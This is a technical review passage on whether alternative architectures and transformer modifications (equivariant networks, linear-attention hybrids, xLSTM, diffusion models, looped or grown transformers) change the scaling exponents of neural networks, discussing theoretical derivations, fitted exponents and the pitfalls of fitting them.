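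The training term comes from the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. The model must score a token far above the rest to give it a probability near 1. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent for a one-layer model, roughly as follows. Let s be the typical size of the scores. Once s is large, the model is nearly certain about most tokens, and its remaining errors come from close calls, which make up a share of cases proportional to 1/s. Loss therefore falls as 1/s. The gradient that drives further growth in s is the slope of this curve, so it shrinks as 1/s². Solving ds/dτ ∝ 1/s² gives s ∝ τ^(1/3), so the loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

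This holds only while the scores are large but still well short of their targets. When the target distribution is spread almost evenly over many tokens, the one-layer model learns much faster, at a roughly exponential rate. Next-token distributions in real text are peaked enough that the slow regime applies.

Attention also uses a softmax, to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. In a follow-up, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) show that any softmax that has to learn peaked distributions can slow the whole model in the same way. In a 12-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, attention scores were still growing at close to the one-third power late in training, after the output scores had stopped. They also trained a small model to copy another model's raw output scores, which bypasses the output softmax,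 and the one-third tail remained. Attention would therefore probably still be the bottleneck in an architecture that only stopped predicting over the whole vocabulary at once, which the February paper had suggested as a way to escape the slow regime.

The width term comes from superposition. A model describes each token with m numbers but has to represent far more than m concepts, so it gives the concepts overlapping directions, which makes them interfere. The average squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, and the loss falls at the same rate. The depth term comes from layers that make similar small corrections to the same estimate. Averaging ℓ independent errors makes the squared error fall as 1/ℓ.

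The number of parameters, N, grows as m²ℓ, where m is width and ℓ is depth. The best shape keeps width proportional to depth, so both grow as N^(1/3), and the width and depth terms in the loss combine into one that falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent for data is also one third, which makes the compute exponent, γ, one sixth. At the best allocation of compute, limited training accounts for half the reducible loss, limited width for a third and limited depth for a sixth.

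The formula also shows how much overcoming one limiting mechanism would help. If a new design raised the training exponent from 1/3 to 1/2 and changed nothing else, γ would rise to 1/5, and halving the reducible loss would take 32 times the compute instead of 64. A better use of depth would help less. Liu and Gore note that if layers acted as successive steps of one smooth calculation, the depth term would fall as 1/ℓ³. With the model's shape adjusted accordingly, γ would be 3/16, and halving the reducible loss would take about 40 times the compute.

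They expect smaller changes, such as mixture of experts and looping, to leave all three exponents unchanged. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and a looped model applies the same block of layers several times. Both changes could still improve the coefficients, especially the one for depth.

### How well do the theories fit real models?

Liu and Gore mostly hold the exponents at their theoretical values and fit only the coefficients, but they also report results with the exponents allowed to vary. The table includes their results for Farseer, another published set of scaling runs.

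| Exponent (predicted value) | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time or data (1/3) | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Width (1) | | 0.87 ± 0.06 | |
| Depth (1) | | 0.97 ± 0.20 | |
| Model size (1/3) | | | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The time and data exponents agree well with theory. The width and size exponents are two to three standard errors below the predicted values, which suggests either that the law is only approximate or that the error bars are too narrow. Liu and Gore dropped 10 of the 245 Chinchilla points and 80 of the 404 Farseer points as undertrained. They chose these cutoffs by how well their own formula fitted the remaining points, which may slightly favour the formula. They admit that Pythia covers too small a range of widths and depths to determine those terms, and they present universality as a hypothesis. A bigger limitation is that all three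 families are standard transformers, so the fits support an exponent of one sixth for those but can't show that a different architecture would have the same one.

A data exponent of one third is also about twice what Cagnetta and colleagues predict and measure. Liu and Gore suggest that the lower values describe early training, before the model's predictions become peaked. Liu and colleagues add that the lower values come from an analysis that ignores the irreducible loss. This objection is serious because ignoring that loss could lower both the predicted and measured exponents, making them agree even though both are wrong.

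Barkeshli and colleagues' other experiments don't fully support either side. They trained two-layer transformers on simplified versions of English, starting with text in which each token depends only on the one before it. As the text became more complex, the size exponent fell from 0.98 to about 0.5, so it depended on the data. The data exponent was fairly stable, as universality would suggest, but at 0.46 to 0.55 it was well above one third. These models read only 50 tokens at a time, so the results may not apply to large ones.

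### Why measured exponents are fragile

Small choices in the analysis can change an exponent by as much as the theories' predictions differ. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the loss of six Pythia models against their size, with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times as large.

Including a floor helps, but the result still depends on the equation used for the fit. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, most of the data exponents were between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas the standard formula assumes a single value. They also replaced that formula with a small neural network trained to predict the loss. This lowered γ from 0.178 to 0.16, which raised the increase in compute needed to halve the reducible loss from 49-fold to 76-fold.

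Training settings also affect the slope. In the same group's two-layer models, the size exponent was about 0.35 with standard settings and 0.5 with a recipe that adjusts initial values and learning rates as models get wider. Batch size and text length also differed between these runs, so the recipe may not explain the whole difference. But if a training recipe can change a fitted exponent this much, researchers who test architectures with different recipes could easily mistake the recipe's effect for the architecture's.

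In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested how much a fitted scaling law depends on the choice of runs. They trained 22 transformers with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, in shapes from very wide to very deep, and saved more than 4,000 checkpoints. They estimated the exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute. In the Chinchilla formula, this exponent and the slope of the loss both depend on α and β. The exponent was 0.46 when they used all the main checkpoints and 0.80 when they used only those past 120 billion tokens. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 2.9 times larger under the first fit and 6.3 times larger under the second. Fitting the full Chinchilla formula gave more consistent exponents, mostly around 0.7, but these disagree with the 0.46 from the first fit.

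Readers often can't check for such problems. Of the 51 scaling papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 19 provided analysis code and 17 provided scores or checkpoints. Only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Among the surveyed papers that reported how many data points they used to fit each law, most used fewer than 50.

### What a convincing comparison needs

It is easy to mistake a lower floor for a steeper slope, because a steeper slope makes only a small difference to the loss at first. If two architectures start with a reducible loss of 0.5, and γ is one sixth for one and one fifth for the other, their reducible losses differ by only 0.03 after a thousandfold increase in compute. The floors in the two Chinchilla fits differ by 0.13, about four times as much.

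Researchers therefore need to train both architectures on the same text over at least three orders of magnitude of compute, and preferably more. They should tune the learning rate, batch size and shape of each one at several scales, because a baseline whose settings get worse as it grows will have a flatter curve for reasons unrelated to its architecture. When fitting the curves, they should give each architecture its own loss floor and check whether a shared exponent, with different coefficients and floors, explains the results almost as well as separate exponents. The best way to compare the two fits is to leave out the largest runs, predict their loss from the smaller ones and see which fit comes closer.

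Wang proposes a more demanding test, with two architectures and two tasks. Researchers would measure how quickly each architecture learns the important parts of each task, and use this to predict which will have the larger exponent on that task. If a different architecture has the larger exponent on each task, as predicted, better tuning of one architecture is unlikely to explain the results.

### Architectures that match the structure of the task

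The clearest reported change in an exponent comes from chemistry. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An equivariant network has this symmetry built in, while an ordinary network has to learn it from examples. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) trained four types of network to predict energies and forces, using up to 34 million examples.

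| Network | Treatment of geometry | Size exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No built-in symmetry | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.14 | about 130 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 | about 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.26 | about 15 times |
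| eSEN | Higher-order geometric features | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.40 | about 6 times |

The differences are far larger than the fitting problems above would normally produce. The floor is also less of a concern here because the target values come from a physical calculation rather than a writer's free choice, and the fitted floors were close to zero. Equivariant networks use chips less efficiently, but the ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical hardware. The compute exponent also rose when they let a single architecture, eSEN, use higher-order features.

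They then tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry by adding a penalty for wrong predictions on five rotated copies of each molecule. Training took about six times as much compute, and the compute exponent did not change. At least for this task, training the network towards the right structure was not enough to steepen the curve.

This evidence is limited because the four networks differ in more than their symmetry, and every model was small enough to train on a single GPU. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tuned the settings mainly on models with about a million parameters and took the settings for eSEN from earlier work. Ordinary transformers were unstable on this task, so the baseline is another kind of network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also cite a different geometric task on which networks without built-in symmetry caught up when given rotated training examples and enough compute.

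*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) studies the other case, which is closer to language. It uses artificial sentences generated from a tree of rules. A symbol at the top expands into a short string of symbols, each of these expands in turn, and the model predicts the last token of the resulting sentence. The paper compares transformers with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position.

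In this language, the same rules apply everywhere in a sentence. Once a convolutional network has learned a rule in one position, it can apply it in all the others, then look for patterns among the higher-level symbols it has recovered. A transformer has to find the rules for distant parts of the sentence from much weaker correlations between raw tokens. If every symbol has r possible expansions, each further level of the tree takes r² times as much data for the transformer but only r times as much for the convolutional network. Learning a level reduces the loss equally for both, so the convolutional network has twice the exponent. In one experiment, with four expansions per symbol and 16 symbols at each level, the predicted exponents were 1/2 for the transformer and 1 for the convolutional network. Halving the reducible loss should then take four times the data for the transformer and twice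 the data for the convolutional network, and the measured curves followed these slopes.

This comparison meets several of the conditions above. Cagnetta and colleagues could calculate the floor because they had written the language. Changing the transformer's optimizer shifted its curve without changing the slope. When they let the convolutional network's filters differ between positions, it learned the early levels as quickly as before but then slowed to the transformer's pace. Reusing the same filter at every position was therefore the main cause of the convolutional network's steeper curve.

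But they also gave the convolutional network filters that exactly fit the tree. English has no tree of fixed shape and no exact symmetry like rotation, so it isn't clear what the equivalent would be. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore think some built-in structure might still help. Usually only a small part of a long text matters for the next token, and a model that could narrow down in advance which parts might matter would not need such sharply focused attention. But they also consider that intelligence may require picking out a few relevant things from a vast number, in which case slow power-law learning may be unavoidable.

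## Do rivals to the transformer scale better?

Designers of rival architectures have mostly changed how the model stores and retrieves earlier text, rather than building the structure of language into it. One such change, from the LSTM to the transformer, produced a gain that grew with scale. Several newer designs beat a standard transformer for the same training compute, and one is part of a model near the frontier. So far, though, their advantage looks like a better coefficient, and nobody has shown that any of them has a larger scaling exponent.

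### The transformer's advantage over the LSTM

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, was the leading architecture for language before the transformer. It reads one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a fixed-length vector, which it rewrites after every token. It can use a name that appeared 500 tokens ago only if the vector still holds that name after 500 rewrites, whereas a transformer's attention step can access the name directly.

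Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers in 2020. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers of the same size, but their predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context, while those of transformers kept improving through all 1,024 tokens. The gap in average loss widened as the models grew.

Cagnetta and colleagues' theory offers an explanation, since it attributes the fall in loss to growth in usable context. If a model's usable context stopped growing at 100 tokens, its loss would stop falling at a floor specific to that model. If their estimate for Wikipedia text (p = 0.265) held over this range, ten times as much usable context would cut the reducible loss by 46%. The transformer's growing advantage may therefore have come from a lower floor as much as from a larger exponent.

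### Ten architectures in one comparison

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2023), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google tested whether other designs could repeat this success. They trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained each model to fill in missing stretches of web text, for the same number of steps, and then trained it further on language-understanding tasks. They plotted the results against the number of operations in one pass through the model and fitted a straight line for each architecture. The table shows some of the slopes.

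| Architecture | Main difference from the standard transformer | Slope, loss | Slope, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Universal Transformer | Reuses the same layer | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Evolved Transformer | Layout found by automated search | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Lightweight convolution | Mixes only nearby tokens | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| MLP-Mixer | Mixes tokens with fixed weights | 0.32 | −0.03 |
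| Performer | Linear-time attention | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Switch Transformer | Mixture of experts | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The standard transformer had the steepest lines on both measures, but the rankings changed with size. Among the smallest models, the Evolved Transformer had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer (2.45 against 2.47), but among the largest its loss was higher (1.55 against 1.49). Lightweight convolution was close to the transformer at the smallest size, but its loss was 0.26 higher at the largest. Tay and colleagues advised caution about doing an expensive training run with any architecture that drastically changes attention.

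These slopes differ from the scaling exponents discussed so far because all the models saw the same amount of text, so the lines show the effect of model size alone. The lines also have no floor, which tends to give a lower slope to an architecture that already does well at small sizes. The Switch Transformer has one of the lowest slopes in the table, yet its "large" version reached a loss of 1.56 with 23 trillion operations per pass, while the transformer's reached 1.61 with 34 trillion. The Switch Transformer's smaller versions were already good, and Tay and colleagues admit that they scaled up the largest one badly.

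The Performer's poor result is harder to excuse, because its loss was higher than the transformer's at every size and so had more room to fall. Going from 224 million to 739 million parameters lowered its loss by only 0.07, half as much as the same step did for the transformer. This gave good reason to doubt that linear-time attention could scale at all.

### Replacing attention with a fixed-size memory

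Attention takes a lot of memory and computation because it keeps information about every earlier token. For each one, an attention layer stores a key, a vector used for matching, and a value, which holds the token's information. To process a new token, the layer compares a query vector with all the stored keys and adds up the values, weighted by how well their keys match. The cache of keys and values grows with the text, and the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

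Linear attention removes the softmax from this weighting. The sum over earlier tokens then simplifies:

Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q = S q

The matrix S summarizes all earlier keys and values, so the layer can discard the originals. To add a token, it computes S + vkᵀ. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) explains that this reduces computation for a text of T tokens from order T² to order T and makes memory constant.

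The drawback is interference. Looking up one key returns its value plus a share of every other value, proportional to how much their keys overlap. Keys at right angles to each other don't interfere, but a 96-dimensional space has room for only 96 of them, and a long document has many thousands of tokens.

Newer designs manage the limited space better. Mamba, a state-space model, makes old contents fade at a rate that depends on the current token. Gated DeltaNet also clears out whatever the memory held under a key before it writes a new value there:

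S ← αS(I − βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ

The number α shrinks the whole memory, while β controls how much of the old entry to remove, with β = 1 removing all of it. Kimi Delta Attention, from Moonshot AI, uses a separate α for each channel of the memory. xLSTM, a modern successor to the LSTM, also has a matrix memory with learned rates of forgetting. In all these designs the update is linear in S, so a chip can combine many updates and process a long stretch of text in parallel. The original LSTM's updates could not be combined this way, which made it slow to train.

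Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Olmo Hybrid* that, for a text of 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer in their 7-billion-parameter design would cache 512 mebibytes, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1. They tested how this compression affects recall using short programs that set a long list of bits, after which the model had to give the value of one of them. Guessing would be right half the time. The transformer was nearly perfect at every length, but a pure Gated DeltaNet model got 83% right with 64 bits and 68% with 128.

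A second test, which favoured the recurrent model, involved tracking a long series of updates to a program's variables. This requires step-by-step computation that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do for arbitrarily long sequences. The transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of updates grew, while Gated DeltaNet's stayed near perfect. A hybrid with full attention in some layers and Gated DeltaNet in the rest did well on both tests and on a third that combined them.

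The update rule matters too. In a summary of Moonshot's results, jianyuh (2025) notes that Kimi Delta Attention solved recall exercises up to 2,048 tokens long on which Mamba2 failed. But *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that even good linear attention is weaker than full attention at retrieval, while hybrids of the two can match or beat full attention. This is why most large models with linear attention are now hybrids.

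### Do recurrent models and hybrids have steeper curves?

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of a purely recurrent model with the transformer. Its 672 training runs covered models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and spanned more than four orders of magnitude in compute. At every compute budget, xLSTM had a lower loss than a transformer modelled on Meta's Llama 2.

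They conclude that xLSTM "outscales" the transformer, but their exponents don't show a steeper slope for xLSTM. At 22 training tokens per parameter, loss fell with the 0.047 power of compute for xLSTM and the 0.050 power for the transformer. At 550 tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.047 and 0.049. These fits don't include a floor below which loss can't fall, so they make the curve of the model with the lower loss look flatter. If the floor were 1.8 and the transformer's loss 2.7, an xLSTM loss lower by 0.08 would explain the difference between 0.050 and 0.047. The two architectures could easily have the same underlying exponent.

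Much of xLSTM's advantage seems to come from its memory updates, which take so little computation that the same amount of compute can train a larger model. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against size, the best xLSTMs and the best transformers fell close to one line. The saving depends on how long the text is relative to the model's width. By the formula in the first section, attention over 8,192 tokens adds about 33% to the computation of a model with a width of 2,048, but only 8% at a width of 8,192. Unless developers also train on longer texts, this part of the gain will shrink as models get wider.

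The best controlled test of a hybrid is Olmo Hybrid, from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. They trained seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on five amounts of text each, with the same data and optimizer settings. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula, including a floor on the loss, to each architecture separately. The last two columns below follow from the fitted exponents.

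| Architecture | Size exponent, α | Data exponent, β | Compute exponent, γ | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.115 | about 400 times |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.111 | about 510 times |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.101 | about 940 times |

The error ranges on these numbers are wide, and Merrill and colleagues could not distinguish the exponents statistically, although the transformer's estimated curve is the steepest. When they gave all three architectures the same exponents, the clearest difference was in the data coefficient, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. With an exponent of 0.22, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much text as the hybrid for the same data penalty.

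They then trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of almost the same size. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a compute multiplier of about 1.5. It needed 49% fewer tokens to get the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Three quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, which takes less compute than full attention. The hybrid replaced these layers rather than the full-attention ones.

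Merrill and colleagues also project that the hybrid's data savings will grow from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion, but this projection relies on the version of the fit with the wide error ranges. At 10²² FLOP, the same fit puts the hybrid's loss 0.042 below the transformer's, with a 95% interval from 0.14 below to 0.06 above. The measured saving at 7 billion parameters is much better evidence than the projected growth.

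To explain the gain, they extend the skills theory from the previous section. In their version, an architecture that can represent more skills exactly needs fewer examples to learn them, which lowers the coefficient and might lower the floor but does not change the exponent. However, in their own results, a version of Gated DeltaNet that is much worse at following updates scaled almost as well as the full version. This fits the theory poorly, and the benefit may come from something else, such as more stable training.

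Other comparisons favour hybrids without showing a steeper slope. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, trained a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, and a full-attention model with the same recipe. The hybrid did better on every group of tasks, but a comparison at one size can't show a slope. *Every Attention Matters* fitted loss against compute for several mixes and found that hybrids consistently beat full attention. Even a mix with seven linear layers for each attention layer did well at large compute budgets.

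*Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) changed Kimi Delta Attention so that a single layer can follow more complicated series of updates. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the new version beat a transformer at language modelling but only matched the original. As with Gated DeltaNet, a greater ability to follow updates did little to improve the modelling of ordinary text.

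Average loss can hide a model's weakness at using distant context, because most tokens are predictable from nearby text. A model could improve slightly on all of these tokens and still fail to find a contract clause 50,000 tokens back. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) therefore fits separate curves for ordinary loss and for a version of perplexity that emphasizes tokens dependent on distant context.

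### Cheaper long texts without a steeper curve

The savings are much larger when a model is in use. Zhang and colleagues report that Kimi Linear needs up to 75% less cache than full attention, because three quarters of its layers keep no cache. They also report that it generates text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens. With a 16,000-token prompt, Beck and colleagues' xLSTM models produced their first token in 30% to 50% less time than transformers of the same size, and the largest xLSTM generated each later token faster than the smallest transformer.

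None of this changes how loss falls with training compute, but it matters a great deal to companies whose models process long documents or write long chains of reasoning before they answer. It could also indirectly lower the floor on loss by making longer contexts practical.

This is probably the main reason hybrids have reached the frontier. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, and a context window of a million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has a similar ratio. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka sees the design as part of a trend towards cheaper inference.

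*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of model performance when it came out. A model with mostly linear attention can therefore compete with the best. K3 provides less evidence about how linear attention affects the scaling curve, because it changed several things at once. Moonshot reports that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, K2, but that figure includes the effects of the new attention, a new way of connecting layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training.

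### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models replace next-token prediction but often still use a transformer as their network. In the most common type, training hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the rest. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time, which can be faster than writing one token at a time. Open models are reported to run about 2.5 times as fast at similar accuracy, and commercial systems up to 10 times as fast.

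Diffusion language models train less efficiently than models that predict the next token, because they have to learn to fill in blanks in any order. According to a widely cited 2025 estimate, they need 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) checked this estimate with about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*.

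| Training and scoring method | Compute needed, relative to next-token prediction, at 10²⁰ FLOP | Exponent, fitted without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 1 | 0.0618 |
| Full diffusion, older scoring | 17.8 | 0.0623 |
| Same models, exact scoring | 12.8 | 0.0659 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 | 0.0654 |
| Blocks of 32, separate encoder and decoder | 7.8 | 0.0624 |
| Blocks of 8, separate encoder and decoder | 4.6 | 0.0635 |
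| Blocks of 4, separate encoder and decoder | 3.0 | 0.0627 |

Nearly a third of the original gap came from the scoring method. The older method gives only an upper bound on the loss, and it averages over random orders that the model never uses when it generates text. Wang and colleagues instead scored each model in the order it would fill in the blanks.

The other savings came from making diffusion more like ordinary next-token prediction. A block model generates blocks from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block, so with a block size of one it would predict the next token. The separate encoder saves compute because the finished text doesn't have to pass through the whole network.

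Diffusion's slightly larger exponents don't mean it will catch up. Even if the fits held forever, full diffusion would overtake next-token prediction only at around 10³⁷ FLOP, about a hundred billion times the compute of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run. The fits also leave out the loss floor, which makes diffusion's scaling look better by comparison. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the fitted losses are about 2.78 for full diffusion and 2.38 for next-token prediction, so if both have the same floor, more of diffusion's loss is reducible. With a floor of 1.5, the exponent for diffusion's reducible loss would be about 15% smaller than next-token prediction's.

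*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports more promising results for a variant that replaces tokens with random ones instead of blanks. In 510 runs with models of 25 million to 570 million parameters, this variant scaled best among the types of diffusion tested, and the paper suggests that it could eventually outscale next-token prediction. That inference is risky because it relies on small differences between exponents from separate studies with different setups. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares several types of diffusion with next-token prediction in larger models, which have billions of parameters but are still far smaller than Kimi K3.

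### Do hardware and tuning favour the transformer?

Perhaps the transformer wins because today's chips and training methods suit it. GPUs are fastest at large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a transformer's work, and engineers have spent years refining its training settings. Sara Hooker, one of the AI100 panelists, coined the term "hardware lottery" in 2020 for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available chips. A rival with a larger scaling exponent could do worse in its first small experiments and so never be trained at large scale. Tay and colleagues concede that untried settings might have made some of the architectures they tested work at larger scale.

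Hardware can't explain all the results. Most of these studies measure compute in operations rather than hours, so running slowly doesn't count against a rival. The LSTM also made worse predictions than a transformer with the same number of parameters, and faster chips would not have changed that.

Tuning has sometimes favoured the transformer's rivals. Beck and colleagues trained both xLSTM and the transformer with a recipe they had developed for xLSTM, which may exaggerate its advantage. The Olmo Hybrid run had the opposite bias, because Merrill and colleagues kept most of the settings from Olmo 3, a transformer. They also adjusted the hybrid's shape until it trained slightly faster than Olmo 3 on the same hardware. The hybrid still outperformed Olmo 3, which makes its 1.5-fold gain more credible and suggests that better tuning could increase it.

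But the objection is still strong for architectures that nobody has tested at scale. Mamba, xLSTM and Gated DeltaNet all have linear updates, which their designers chose largely because GPUs can process them in parallel. A network with more complex updates might compute things that these can't, but it would have to process each text in order, as the LSTM did. To find out whether such a network has a steeper curve, a laboratory would have to accept much slower training on current chips, without small-scale evidence that the curve would be steeper.

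## Can changes within the transformer steepen its curve?

Smaller changes are easier to test because a modified transformer still runs well on current chips, so researchers can compare it with the original at many sizes. In September 2026 Chen and colleagues reported the best evidence so far that such a change can raise the scaling exponent. The increase is only about 5%, though, and a lower floor or a slowly improving coefficient could also explain their measurements. Mixture of experts, which many frontier developers already use, saves much more compute, and its advantage may also grow with scale.

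### A transformer that grows during training

Chen and colleagues split the transformer's layers into three roughly equal groups, called the prelude, the core and the coda. The prelude turns the input text into vectors, the core processes them, and the coda turns the result into a prediction. The model can run the core once, as an ordinary transformer does, or several times.

One of their changes is a boundary operator, which the model applies before each pass through the core and again before the coda:

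h ← Norm(h) + αe

Here h is the vector that the model has built up for a token, Norm rescales it to a standard length, and α is a tuned constant. Each layer of a standard transformer adds its output to h. As h gets longer, the additions from later layers matter less, so the deepest layers may contribute little. Rescaling h lets later layers change it as much as earlier ones do, and adding e keeps the original input available to them. The operator takes hardly any computation.

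Their other change, model growth, makes the model deeper partway through training. The model starts with two passes through the core and switches to four between halfway and four fifths of the way through training. In tied growth, every pass uses the same parameters, so the model takes up no more memory. In untied growth, the training program copies the core, and the copies learn separately. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so a model that is deep from the start may waste compute on layers it can't use yet.

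They trained eight families of models, each in seven or eight sizes, on compute budgets from about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. The table shows each variant's compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the standard transformer needs to match it. The last column gives the exponent the variant would need for its multiplier to grow as fast as the table shows, assuming the standard transformer's exponent is 0.111.

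| Variant | Multiplier at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper standard transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.111 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 | 0.114 |
| Boundary operator, two cores with separate parameters | 1.19 | 1.34 | 0.114 |
| Tied growth | 1.12 | 1.36 | 0.116 |
| Untied growth | 1.30 | 1.55 | 0.116 |

Chen and colleagues chose these variants to isolate each change. The deeper standard transformer has as many layers as the two-core model, but its advantage does not grow with scale, so the two-core model's growing gain must come from the boundary operator rather than the extra depth. Untied growth adds only the switch from two passes to four, and its lead over the two-core model widens from 1.09 to 1.16 times. Sharing parameters between passes takes about 15% more compute at every scale, so it changes the curve's coefficient.

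They also tuned each family separately, searching for the best settings on a small model, then for the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, the best time to grow and the best way to lower the learning rate as models get larger. By their fitted rule, a standard transformer with 1.8 billion parameters needs less than a fifth of the learning rate that suits one with 210 million. The variants need a smaller reduction, so a comparison with fixed learning rates would have exaggerated their advantage. Training the variants with the standard transformer's settings understates their advantage. When Chen and colleagues trained the boundary-operator models this way, they still did better, but their lead stopped growing.

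### How small is the change?

On FineWeb, a large collection of web text, the fitted exponent was 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for untied growth. Halving the reducible loss would therefore take about 510 times the compute with the standard transformer and 380 times with untied growth. On FineWeb-Edu, which contains more educational pages, the exponents were 0.1095 and 0.1146, a similar increase.

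Under the formula in the first section, the FineWeb exponents imply that the multiplier grows 12% with every tenfold increase in compute. The measured multiplier grew a little more slowly, from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold range, or about 9% per tenfold increase. Growth in the first section's example was nearly 60%. At the fitted rate of 12%, compute must grow more than a millionfold for the multiplier to double.

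Chen and colleagues tested the curve beyond the range of the fit by training an untied-growth model on FineWeb-Edu. The model grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters and used 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about eight times the largest budget in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. Based on their fitted curves, the multiplier is 1.6 for 10²⁰ FLOP, 1.8 for this run and 2.7 for 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the exponent is so small, a multiplier of 2.7 corresponds to only about 10% less reducible loss.

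The same model matched GPT-3 13B on CORE, a set of 22 tests, with about a twentieth of the compute. Most of that reduction is not due to the architecture. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and was trained on different text, and its CORE score is an estimate from a separate evaluation. Chen and colleagues project that a standard transformer with their modern data and training methods would need 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as untied growth to reach GPT-3's scores.

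### Is it really the exponent?

If Liu and Gore are right that generic mechanisms fix the exponents, the growing multipliers that Chen and colleagues found must have another cause. The simplest would be a poorly tuned baseline, but Chen and colleagues' tuning makes that fairly unlikely. When they added scaling rules for the standard transformer's other settings, its compute needs changed by at most about 3%, while the boundary operator's multiplier grew by 12% over the same range.

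The treatment of the floor is a more serious weakness, because a lower floor can also make a multiplier grow. Chen and colleagues fitted the floor to the standard transformer and used the same value for every variant, so the standard errors on their exponents, all below 0.001, don't include uncertainty about the floor. Untied growth leads by roughly 0.05 in loss at both ends of the range. A floor 0.05 lower, with the same exponent and coefficient, would also produce this pattern.

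A lower floor explains the other variants less well. The boundary operator's lead in loss widens by about a fifth between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, and tied growth's lead widens by more than half. Fitting these results with the old exponent would require a lower floor and a slightly worse coefficient. Developers might prefer a lower floor, since a difference of 0.05 would make the multiplier at 10²⁵ FLOP at least 4 rather than 2.7. But the slope of the reducible loss would not change.

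The coefficient could also be improving slowly. If untied growth's coefficient were 2.9% below the standard transformer's at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 4.8% below it at 10²⁰, the multipliers would match those in the table. Depth could plausibly explain this drift, because the standard transformers in the experiment go from 6 layers at the smallest size to 20 at the largest. When Chen and colleagues kept the depth at 11 layers and made the models only wider, the boundary operator still helped, but its advantage stayed constant.

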